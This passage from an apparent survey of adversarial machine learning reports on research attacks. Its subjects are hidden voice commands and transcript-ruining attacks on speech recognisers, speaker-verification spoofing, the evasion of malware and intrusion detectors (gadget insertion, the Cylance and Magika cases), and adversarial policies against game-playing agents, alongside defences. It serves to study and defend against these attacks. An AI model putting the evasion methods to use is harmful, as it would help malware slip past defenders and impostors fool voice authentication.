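Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose 10 incorrect target sentences at random for each. They counted an attempt as successful only if DeepSpeech's transcription matched the target exactly. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The average distortion was −31 dB, so the peak of the change was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Most results lay between −15 and −45 dB. At −15 dB the peak of the change is about a sixth of the recording's, so some of the changes were not subtle.

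Changes averaging −20 dB also caused clips of classical music to be transcribed as sentences, and The Next Web (2018) reported that Carlini had hidden "OK Google, browse to evil.com" in a passage of Verdi's *Requiem*. Erasing speech was easiest, since a change below −45 dB could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence.

A single step of FGSM could cause errors but not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, because the network's response was too nonlinear. This is evidence that linearity does not fully explain adversarial examples, at least for speech.

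The attack needed full knowledge of the model and about an hour of computing per example. It failed when a loudspeaker played the result to a microphone, and random noise too weak to affect ordinary recordings could also destroy the effect. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived such noise, or MP3 compression, but the change had to be about 10 or 15 dB louder. An attacker therefore had to deliver the altered file directly to the recogniser, which is possible with a service that transcribes uploaded recordings but not with a smart speaker across a room.

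### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A limit on peak loudness is a poor guide to what people hear. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, which is called masking. MP3 compression saves space by discarding the masked sounds, and an attacker can put the adversarial change where it will be masked.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, a widely used recogniser that combines a neural network with older methods. They used the hearing thresholds from MP3 to limit changes to the audio, and varied how far the changes could exceed them. When the changes could exceed the thresholds by up to 40 dB, the attack succeeded on 98 of 100 speech clips. Enforcing the thresholds strictly made the attack much harder. In a separate test with strict thresholds and 500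 optimisation steps, Kaldi's output, compared with the target text, had more word errors than the target had words.

Twenty-two listeners then transcribed original and altered clips. They made errors in 12.59% of the words in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and nobody made out a hidden command. In a direct comparison of sound quality, however, listeners usually rated the original higher.

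Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking against Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser from Google. Their attack first finds a quiet change that produces the target text. It then drops the limit on peak loudness and minimises

$$\ell_{\text{text}}(x + \delta, t) + \alpha \cdot \underset{k}{\text{mean}} \, \max\left(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\right)$$

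where *p<sub>δ</sub>*(*k*) is the strength of the change at frequency *k* and *θ<sub>x</sub>*(*k*) is the masking threshold there. The second term is zero wherever the recording hides the change. The attack raises *α* as long as the target text still comes out.

All 1,000 attempts succeeded, each with a full sentence as its target. Listeners reported background noise in 19% of clean clips, 23% of the masked examples and 66% of examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method. When they heard the original and the masked version side by side, they identified the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An owner who hears only the altered version would therefore have little reason to suspect it.

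### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

Masking did not help the attacks withstand echoes. When Qin and colleagues simulated a room's echoes, their masked examples failed every time, as did those of Carlini and Wagner. They then optimised the change over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested it in 100 others, where about 63% of attempts succeeded without masking and 50% with it. For comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 31% of ordinary sentences perfectly in the same rooms. But listeners heard noise in 83% of the masked examples that could withstand echoes, and Qin and colleagues acknowledged that these did not yet work fully over the air.

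Others had already played attacks through real loudspeakers. According to Qin and colleagues, CommanderSong hid commands in music but changed the music considerably, and a method by Yakura and Sakuma worked well only for phrases of two or three words. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists further physical attacks on speech recognisers up to 2023.

It is still difficult to make an attack both reliable and hard to notice. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) attacked Wav2Vec2, an open-source recogniser, using a portable speaker and a laptop's microphone. The optimisation covered more than 700 simulated rooms and included masking. The best version took 11.5 hours to generate and produced the exact target text in 4 out of 10 playings. Without the simulated rooms, none succeeded. Listeners still perceived the change as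 noise.

These results suggest that it would be difficult to take over a voice-controlled device silently through an ordinary loudspeaker. Ultrasound is silent but requires equipment close by, while attacks through normal speakers have usually been audible, including the garbled commands of 2016, which needed no inside knowledge of Google's recogniser. An attacker may not need to hide the command if the owner is out of the room. Schönherr and colleagues note that Amazon devices had already reacted to a purchase command spoken normally in a television commercial. The harm depends largely on what a device will do without asking for confirmation. The commands that Zhang and colleagues tested on the Amazon Echo included one to open the back door.

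### Ruining a transcript

Attacks that aim only to cause errors have advanced much further. Researchers measure them by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes learned features of a recording instead of adding noise to it. A speech model called WavLM converts the recording into these features, which represent speech sounds at a higher level than raw samples do. After the attack changes them, a second network turns them back into sound. Defences against added noise are poorly suited to catch the result, which is a slightly different rendering of the same speech.

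The attack was optimised on Whisper-small as a surrogate and raised that model's word error rate from 4.75% to 75%. The same recordings produced error rates of 53% on Whisper-large and, on two recognisers of a different design, 40% (HuBERT) and 42% (Wav2Vec2). Against versions of Whisper-small that had undergone adversarial training, the strongest earlier attack reached error rates of 30% to 39%, while this one reached 67% to 71%. Converting the audio into features and back without the attack's objective gave an error rate of only 6.6%, so the conversion alone does not explain the increase.

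Ten listeners judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals and transcribed them with an error rate of 5.47%. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the error rate rose from 7.45% for clean speech to 78%. The test covered three speakers in an indoor setting, so performance in noisy places is uncertain.

Keeping a model private may not protect it from attack, because many companies start from a public model and adapt it to their own language or task, a step called fine-tuning. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) designed attacks using only the public originals, including two versions of Whisper, and tested the altered audio on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the added noise had at most about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech. The attack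 remained effective against models fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of data. A special training procedure reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8%, which is still poor for a working transcription service.

Attackers can also disrupt the recognition of live speech, even though they cannot know what the speaker will say next. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the next words and used the prediction to shape the noise. Generating three seconds of noise took 0.6 seconds on average. The attack raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the rate achieved by the best earlier live attack. The noise had a hundredth of the speech's energy, which people may well notice.

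Nafez and colleagues name voice controls in cars and large transcription services as safety-critical uses. Their experiments make a loss of service there plausible, for example a car that no longer recognizes its driver's commands. They do not show that an outsider could insert a chosen instruction into a private system's transcript. That would require a targeted attack to transfer, which is much harder because the other model must also produce every chosen word. Readers can easily spot a transcript in which most words are wrong, so the risk is greatest where software acts on the text before anyone reads it.

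### Passing as another speaker

Speaker verification checks who is talking instead of what they say. The system scores how similar a new recording is to one the customer made when enrolling, and accepts the speaker if the score exceeds a threshold. An attacker therefore only has to raise that score, and doesn't need to make the system transcribe a particular sentence.

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) altered recordings of one person so that verification models would accept them as another. They tested eight models with three playback and three recording devices, and produced 628,000 attacked samples. To help the changes survive playback, they trained a neural network to imitate the distortion from loudspeaker, room and microphone, and optimised the attack through that network. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points.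 At least 33.5% of attacks succeeded after real playback. They capped the amplitude of the changes to keep them quiet, but the masking experiments showed that listeners may still hear changes limited in this way.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector. When it is set so that its rates of missed attacks and false alarms are equal, both are 11.2%. At that setting, a bank that received a million genuine calls would wrongly flag about 112,000 of them.

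Wang and colleagues mention telephone banking, where a wrong identification could cause customers to lose money or privacy. Their attack computes gradients through a known model and uses a recording of the enrolled customer, and a real call would also pass through a telephone network, so the attack does not directly show that a bank could be fooled. However, they cite an earlier attack, QFA2SR, that worked against commercial services and voice assistants without sending them any test queries, so keeping the model secret is weak protection. If a third of attempts succeed and a bank allows three independent tries, an impostor gets in about 70% of the time. A bank that accepts a voice alone as proof of identity is therefore taking a considerable risk, which it can reduce by requiring a second proof that does not depend on sound.

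## Malware and intrusion detectors, from 2016

An attacker who alters a recording can compute gradients back to the individual sound samples, but with a program the gradients usually stop at the list of features that software extracts before the model runs. The malicious PDF files of 2013 were an easy case, because an attacker could raise a keyword count almost at will. Few programs can be changed this freely. Much of the research since 2016 has therefore dealt with how to turn a list of features that fools a detector into a program that fools it and still runs.

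### Attacks on lists of features

In 2016, Grosse and colleagues attacked neural networks that detect malicious Android apps. Such detectors describe an app by a long list of ones and zeros, which record, for example, whether it requests a certain permission or calls a certain system function. As Rullo (2026) explains in *Phantomware*, the attack used a saliency map, which picks out the features whose change is most likely to produce a wrong answer. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to "harmless", an attacker who may only add features chooses the absent one with the steepest gradient:

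$$i^* = \arg\max_{i:\; x_i = 0} \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The attacker changes this feature from 0 to 1, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the detector accepts the list. Because the attacker only adds features, the malware keeps working, as it did with PDF files.

The attacker now has a new list of features but no app that matches it, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem again. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that turning a 0 into a 1 means adding real code. That code's side effects can undo the gain.

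Suppose a detector gives an app a score of 3.0 and flags anything above zero. If nothing else in the app changed, adding three harmless features that each lower the score by 1.2 would be enough to evade detection. But if the code that adds each feature also calls a function that raises the score by 0.5, each addition lowers the score by only 0.7, and the attacker needs five. If the function raised the score by 1.2 or more, the additions would not lower the score at all, even though the attack had seemed to succeed on the feature list.

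Attackers can avoid this problem by starting from the code. They cut self-contained fragments, called gadgets, out of harmless apps and record which features each one adds. They then search for a combination of gadgets that fools the detector, and every combination they try corresponds to an actual program.

Gadgets also largely meet the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for attacks on real objects. The transformation is available, because anyone can download harmless apps and take code from them. It preserves the malware's function, because the attacker only adds code. It is plausible, because the fragments come from real apps and look like ordinary programming. Robustness to preprocessing is harder to achieve. A defender's tool may remove code that can never run, so the attacker has to make the inserted code look as though it could.

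### Attacks on commercial products

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber used a simpler method to evade a commercial product, Cylance's antivirus software, which relied on a machine-learning model. By studying a copy of the software, they found that text from a particular legitimate program made the model much less likely to flag a file as malicious. When they appended that text to malicious files without changing the code, the product accepted most of them. The good-word attack on spam filters works the same way.

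Later that year, Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked an email filter made by Proofpoint without having a copy of it. The filter wrote its scores into message headers. They collected these scores, trained a surrogate model to reproduce them, and used the surrogate to learn what gave a message a better score. A vendor can make this harder by keeping scores out of headers, but Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that a spammer can learn a great deal from whether test messages get through.

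*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) cites the Cylance case as evidence that partial knowledge can be enough to evade a commercial system. It also explains why testing a single model can mislead. Commercial products generally check files in layers, first against a list of known malicious patterns, then with a model that examines the file without running it, and finally with a model that watches the program run in an isolated environment. Testing one model alone can understate the product's security, because an earlier layer may catch the altered file, or overstate it, because an attacker can concentrate on the files that get past every layer.

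Thorough malware scanners are slow and specialise in one type of file, so Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attachment and route it to the right scanner. Magika was a weak point in Gmail's defences, although it does not look for malware itself. Google had published Magika, including its parameters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google (2025) used the public copy to design files that Magika would send to the wrong scanner.

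Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack used gradients to choose new values for bytes in these regions that could change without affecting what the file does, such as those in comments. For seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. With more changes, the attack always succeeded.

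Fooling Magika does not guarantee that malware will get through Gmail. The team tested the whole system with one malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to a second account they owned. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They had also removed its extension, because Gmail appears to send files named as PDFs to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. This single test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

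The team then looked for a defence that would let Google keep the public version while using a different, private model in Gmail. They assumed that attackers could train surrogates of their own and attack many at once:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model from a different random start | Changing 10 bytes worked 35% of the time with one surrogate, but attackers could recover most of the loss by using more |
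| Examine different, secret parts of the file | Success rose above 90% with enough surrogates |
| Adversarial training | Failed once the attacker changed more bytes than in training; accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training covered 10 changed bytes, and below 90% for 15 |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | Changing 50 bytes worked 20% of the time, even with 512 surrogates |

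Google deployed the last of these in Gmail. The software splits the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block before the model receives it. Full encryption takes at least ten rounds and would hide the patterns the model needs. One round leaves enough for the model to learn from, but attackers without the key cannot tell how a change to the file will affect the model's input. This step adds less than a microsecond per file.

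The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 overstates what the scrambling achieved, because only the first attacker had the exact model. The fairer comparison is with the other private models, which attackers could still fool by training enough surrogates. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the key and the model could still succeed, and that querying the live system directly would work better than relying on transfer. Attackers could also change more than 50 bytes. The defence therefore mainly removes the advantage the public copy gave attackers.

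### Learning to evade from labels alone

Most outsiders have neither a copy of the detector nor its scores. McFadden and colleagues tested how well an attacker could do without either. Their attacker can submit each malicious app to the target detector up to 20 times and sees only whether it is labelled "malicious" or "harmless". The attacker also has a surrogate detector trained on separate data.

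Earlier attacks on Android detectors started a new search for each app. REPLICANT instead uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error, to train a policy that it can reuse on apps outside its training set. Given an app's current features, the policy either adds a gadget or submits the app. During training against the surrogate, the policy earns a large reward for evading detection and loses one point for each gadget it adds and each failed submission. It therefore learns which code to add and when to submit the app.

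The experiments covered seven detectors, from linear models to deep networks, and three lists of features, the shortest with 379 entries and the longest with 11,912. Averaged over 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, 78.8% of the malicious apps evaded detection, after an average of 7.4 submissions. The team also tried sending the target finished apps that had fooled the surrogate, without adjusting them further:

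| How the surrogate differed from the target | Success with the policy | Success with finished apps |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its training examples | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| In the type of model | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| In the list of features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| In model, features and training period | 73.0% | 41.3% |

A finished app evades the target only if the two detectors have similar boundaries between malicious and harmless apps. The policy depends less on the boundary's exact position because it can keep adding harmless code until the target classifies the app as harmless.

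Under the same conditions, the best earlier attack designed for Android succeeded 65.2% of the time, and the best of five reinforcement-learning attacks adapted from Windows malware succeeded about 73% of the time. An attack that chose gadgets and submission times at random succeeded 59.4% of the time. Much of the danger therefore comes from an attacker's ability to borrow harmless code and try 20 times. An operator can reduce this danger by limiting how often a stranger may submit variants of the same app.

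The team tested only malware that every detector had originally caught, so the results do not count ordinary misses as successful attacks. However, they calculated the effect of each gadget from its recorded features instead of building and running every altered app. The attack success rates are accurate only if those records are correct and the combined code works as expected.

### What adversarial training achieved

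McFadden and colleagues then used the attack to strengthen the detectors. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attack policy with full access to the detector, added all the evasive samples the policy produced to the training data, and retrained the detector. Afterwards, a white-box version of REPLICANT succeeded only 9.9% of the time. APG, a white-box attack not used in training, succeeded 16.3% of the time.

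Training the detectors on APG's samples instead was much less effective. APG's attacks still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and REPLICANT's succeeded 62.4% of the time. APG always adds the gadget that seems best at the moment, so its samples tend to be similar. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it is learning, which gave the detectors a wider range of attacks to train on.

The improvement came with a drop in the detectors' average F1 score in the first month of use, from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a lower score means more missed malware, more false alarms, or both.

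In another experiment, the defender trained the detectors on only half of the gadgets. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. The detectors had learned to resist only the particular pieces of borrowed code they were trained on. Rullo describes the same limitation in adversarial training for malware generally. Since attackers can take code from any harmless app, a defender cannot collect every gadget in advance and has to keep updating the training set.

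### Thirty Windows detectors compared

Results for Windows malware had long been hard to compare, because each team used its own data and attacks. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same collection of about 750,000 files, nearly all from 2017 or earlier, and gave each detector four scores between 0 and 1.

The score for ordinary files is the F1 score on a test set from the same collection. The score for later files is the average F1 on programs from 2019 to 2022, and the speed score falls as the detector takes longer to check a file. To measure robustness, the team altered malicious files with several attacks and recorded the detection rate, DR, as the number of bytes changed, *ε*, increased:

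$$R = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{DR}_{\varepsilon} \, d\varepsilon$$

*R* is thus roughly the average detection rate over all sizes of change up to the largest. The attacks overwrote an obsolete part of the file header, inserted new content after the headers, or added sections copied from harmless programs. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times. The largest changes added megabytes, so *R* mostly reflects how well a detector performs when a lot of content is added.

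| Detector | What it examines | Ordinary files | Later files | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB of the file | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB of the file | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | The file drawn as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| BBDnn with voting on fixed-size chunks | As for BBDnn, in pieces | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

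The malware detectors EMBER GBDT and MalConv performed about equally well on ordinary files but very differently under attack. EMBER GBDT combines many decision trees and uses features designed by specialists, such as the functions a program imports and the properties of its sections. MalConv is a neural network that learns from raw bytes. Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge still matters in malware detection.

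The seven Android detectors that REPLICANT evaded also used features chosen by experts, so such features do not guarantee safety. BBDnn's high score may be partly due to where the attacks added content, since BBDnn processes only the first 100 KB of a file and anything added after that has no effect. An attack that changes the file near its start might do better.

### Why certified models scored poorly

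Twenty-four of the 30 models used methods that can provide certified robustness. Some of these methods delete or blank out random bytes in many copies of a file, classify each copy, and take the majority result. Others divide the file into chunks, classify each chunk, and take the majority result. If the majority is large enough, changing a limited number of bytes cannot overturn it.

The attacks in EXE-Bench were not limited in this way. Suppose a detector splits each file into 12 chunks and takes a majority vote, and it classifies 8 chunks of one file as malicious. The attacker doubles the file's length with harmless content. The original program now fills only about six chunks, of which perhaps four still look malicious. The vote is now 8 to 4 for harmless, although the file still contains all the malicious code.

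All the voting versions of BBDnn scored lower for robustness (0.45 to 0.62) than the ordinary version (0.79). Voting helped two weaker networks, in one case raising the score from 0.01 to 0.19. Attacking the voting models directly would have taken too much computing power, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files designed to fool other models. A direct attack could have lowered the voting models' scores further.

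These results do not contradict the mathematical guarantees, which apply only to changes within a stated budget. The team did not calculate the guarantees and had to simplify some of the models to run them. Buyers should compare the certified budget with what an attacker can actually do, because a guarantee that covers a few hundred changed bytes is of little use against someone who can add megabytes.

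The benchmark also left out adversarially trained models. The fastest published method for training them had taken 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, less than half the number in the benchmark's training set.

### Concept drift

MalConv's score fell from 0.99 to 0.52 on later files without any adversarial attack. Malware authors write new programs and harmless software also changes, so the patterns a detector learned become less reliable, which researchers call concept drift. In the Windows collection used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), 27% to 50% of the malware families in each month after the first were absent the month before.

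Companies retrain their detectors on recent samples, but McFadden and colleagues found that this barely reduced the success of an attack on Android detectors. They updated the detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps. This raised the average F1 score over three years from 26.7 to 49.8, but a white-box attack policy trained at the start still succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.9% without updates.

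Ordinary updates also reduced the benefit of adversarial training. The same attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against adversarially trained detectors that received no updates, and 19.4% of the time against those that did. When the team added a round of adversarial training to every update, the rate stayed at 0.6%, and the F1 score was 49.0, almost as high as with ordinary updates. But the 0.1% and 0.6% rates apply only to an attacker who never adapts. When the team trained new attack policies against adversarially trained detectors, 9.9% of attempts succeeded.

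Li and colleagues studied a detector designed to handle drift. It converts each program into an image and is trained to represent old and new malware similarly, so that it can learn from only 500 newly labelled files a month. They first attacked it with PGD, using full knowledge of the model to make slight changes to the image's pixels. They also used MalGuise, which changes the program itself by rerouting function calls through added code, without altering what the program does. The detector's scores guided MalGuise's search for effective changes.

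PGD succeeded every time against the undefended detector, and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. Adversarial training against each attack reduced that attack's success rate, to as little as 3.2% for PGD and 5.1% for MalGuise. But detectors trained against MalGuise still failed every time under PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently protect against MalGuise.

Even against PGD, protection depended on the perturbation budget used in training. The 3.2% applies to the smaller of two budgets. When the attacker used a budget four times as large as in training, the best defence let through 70% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 2%. It did much better when trained on the larger budget.

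The two success rates also measure different things. The 100% for PGD shows that the network is fragile, but an altered image need not correspond to any program that runs. The 13% for MalGuise comes from real programs, so it is closer to the practical risk from that attack. It does not show that image-based detectors are hard to evade, however, because a low success rate may reflect the limits of the method more than the strength of the detector. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time when Li and colleagues ran it on MalConv, whereas in EXE-Bench the image-based detector was the one that failed against even the weakest attacks.

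### The dispute over intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and alerts security staff to signs of an attack. Older systems look for known attack patterns. Those based on machine learning usually classify whole connections, using features such as duration, the number of packets, and the bytes sent in each direction. Many researchers have reported high success rates for attacks on these models, but most altered the features rather than the traffic itself.

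elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first released in 2023, that these results say little about real networks. An outsider can change packets but has no access to the features that the system computes from them, and generally does not know which features it uses. Many features depend on each other. An attacker cannot make a connection last longer while also shortening the gaps between packets in both directions, for example. Others, such as the number of bytes the target sends back, depend on the target's behaviour.

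Attackers also get little feedback from an intrusion detection system because it alerts only its operators, whereas a malware author can test a file against an antivirus program. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that attackers with enough access to see the system's output could try changes until one worked, without needing gradients. The altered traffic must also reach its destination and still do harm, and researchers have published many attacks without checking this.

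They reviewed papers published since 2022 and identified three attacks as the most practical:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind changes (2024) | Adds random padding to packets from an infected computer | Effects vary between models, and padding can make traffic easier to detect |
| Indirect observation (2025) | Infers the system's reactions from signs such as response times | The signs also vary with network load and hardware, and long observation may attract attention |
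| Surrogate model (2023) | Trains a substitute on captured traffic, then changes the timing, number and size of packets | The experiment gave the attacker half of the target's training data |

All three change real traffic and are meant to preserve its harmful function. The objections make success less certain but don't rule it out. Blind padding takes almost no effort, so it could be worthwhile even if it works unreliably. An attacker who controls a computer inside the organisation can also watch some of the traffic that the detector sees, although probably not half of its training data.

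elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether retraining protects a detector. They computed FGSM, PGD and similar attacks with full knowledge of three models, then retrained the models daily on ordinary data. The attacks did serious damage on the first day. After one retraining, attacks based on the old gradients had little effect, and all three models were again more than 90% accurate.

This is good evidence that precise feature changes go out of date quickly, at least in a three-day experiment, but weaker evidence that retraining stops evasion. The monthly updates to Android detectors hardly hindered REPLICANT, whose policy chooses its changes according to the features it observes. Malware and network traffic are different problems, so this result may not carry over, but it shows that an attack can survive retraining if it does not depend on the exact gradients of one model.

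In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, also from 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy compared about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors. Networks with fewer layers were harder to attack, and about 30 features worked better than either 12 or the full set of 123. At the largest budget, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a small network with one hidden layer and no special defence, but more than half the time against adversarially trained deep networks.

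Using fewer features makes sense, since it leaves an attacker fewer values to change. But the comparison varied depth and the number of features together, and only the deep networks received adversarial training. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the small network's resistance to its activation function, whose gradient is often exactly zero. The neural networks that examined PDF files in 2013 also seemed robust only because the gradient had stalled the attack. An attack that does not rely on these gradients might succeed more often against the small network too.

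The critics are right that success rates from altered feature tables do not measure the risk to a working network. elShehaby and Matrawy also cite earlier work that found no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients, though this does not show that they couldn't. The argument that these attacks are impractical rests mainly on secrecy, which varies between systems. Outsiders have little to study when a system is built in-house, but a commercial one may be available to anyone who buys it, as Cylance's antivirus was, even if each customer configures it differently.

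An operator can test the remaining risk without the model's gradients. Security staff can run working attacks through the installed system on an isolated network, vary the padding, timing and number of packets, and count how many attacks still work but no longer trigger an alarm.

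## Game-playing and control policies, from 2017

A policy is the trained rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Policies play games, steer vehicles and control robots' legs. Each action changes the situation and therefore what the agent observes next, so one mistake can affect later decisions, whereas a malware detector judges each file separately. Developers usually train policies by reinforcement learning, to maximize the total reward over a whole game or journey.

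Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. After training, an attacker can falsify what the policy observes, overwrite its commands, or act in the environment in a way that causes it to make a mistake.

### How an error grows

An attacker who can alter every observation slightly wants to cause as much harm as possible over the whole run:

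$$\max_{\delta_0, \delta_1, \ldots} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad a_t = \pi(o_t + \delta_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

At step *t*, the world is in state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The policy *π* receives the observation *o<sub>t</sub>* plus the attacker's change *δ<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, and *c* measures the harm that action does. The environment *P* then produces the next state, so a change at one step affects every later step.

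Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and an attacker shifts its heading reading by one degree. If the policy steers until the reading shows straight ahead, the car drifts sideways by about 0.35 metres per second. After five seconds it is 1.7 metres off course and partly in the next lane, although each reading was wrong by only one degree. The control loop can also help the defender, because a policy that measures the car's distance from the lane markings would detect the drift and steer back.

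Some mistakes are impossible to recover from. If an attack gives a robot a 1% chance of falling at each step, it has a 95% chance of falling within 300 steps. An attacker can also wait for a moment when one wrong action is enough to cause failure. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an attack that searches for such moments. It needed to alter only one step in the driving simulator TORCS and two in the video games Pong and Breakout, while an earlier method altered a quarter of all steps.

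### Altered observations

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to attack trained policies with adversarial examples, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They applied FGSM to the screen images of four Atari games. Changing each pixel by a thousandth of its range often cut the policy's score by half or more. Changes computed on one policy also lowered the scores of others trained separately for the same game, though by less.

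These experiments used images as inputs, so they provide little evidence about policies that read positions, joint angles or board states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) tested attacks on a simulated robot's own state readings. A policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned an average reward of 3,168 on correct readings and 2,915 when random noise altered them. The strongest attack of the same size reduced the average to 733.

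Ordinary adversarial training failed badly here, as policies attacked during half of their training earned a reward of only 174 on correct readings. A different method, which penalises the policy for changing its action when the readings change slightly, kept the reward on correct readings above 3,500. The strongest attack still reduced it to between 1,200 and 1,400.

### Opponents trained to make a policy fail

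In many settings an attacker cannot edit a policy's inputs directly but can influence them by acting in the same environment. A pedestrian can step into the road, for example, and a trader can place orders that other firms' software will read. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether such actions alone could make a policy fail.

The experiments used four two-player games in a physics simulator: a penalty shoot-out, a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, and sumo wrestling between four-legged robots. Each player receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims were existing policies trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which a policy practises against copies or earlier versions of itself.

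Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an opponent against it, rewarded only for winning. The opponent could play unlimited games against the victim but had no access to its parameters. Training ran for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In the blocking game, the adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

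To find out why, the team hid the adversary from the victim by replacing its joint positions with fixed values typical of the start of a game:

| Opponent | Games the opponent won when visible | Games the opponent won when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

Hiding a normal opponent from the runner made the runner play worse, but hiding the adversary almost completely restored the runner's play. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of these games, so unusual behavior alone does not explain the result either.

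The attack's success varied with the game and the victim. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. It did much worse against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24, which fits the argument that many small effects add up. But four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

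Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. The team then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first, but it had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its path. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that more retraining might remove the failures that come from confusion alone.

In safety-critical systems, the victim network is normally frozen. Engineers validate a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This also gives an attacker a fixed target to practise against.

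### The attack on KataGo

The simulated athletes were not especially good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely.

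KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. A search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it explores before each move. The team estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The adversary began as a randomly initialised network and played repeatedly against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little, training started against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary improved, it faced stronger versions, which were then allowed to search more.

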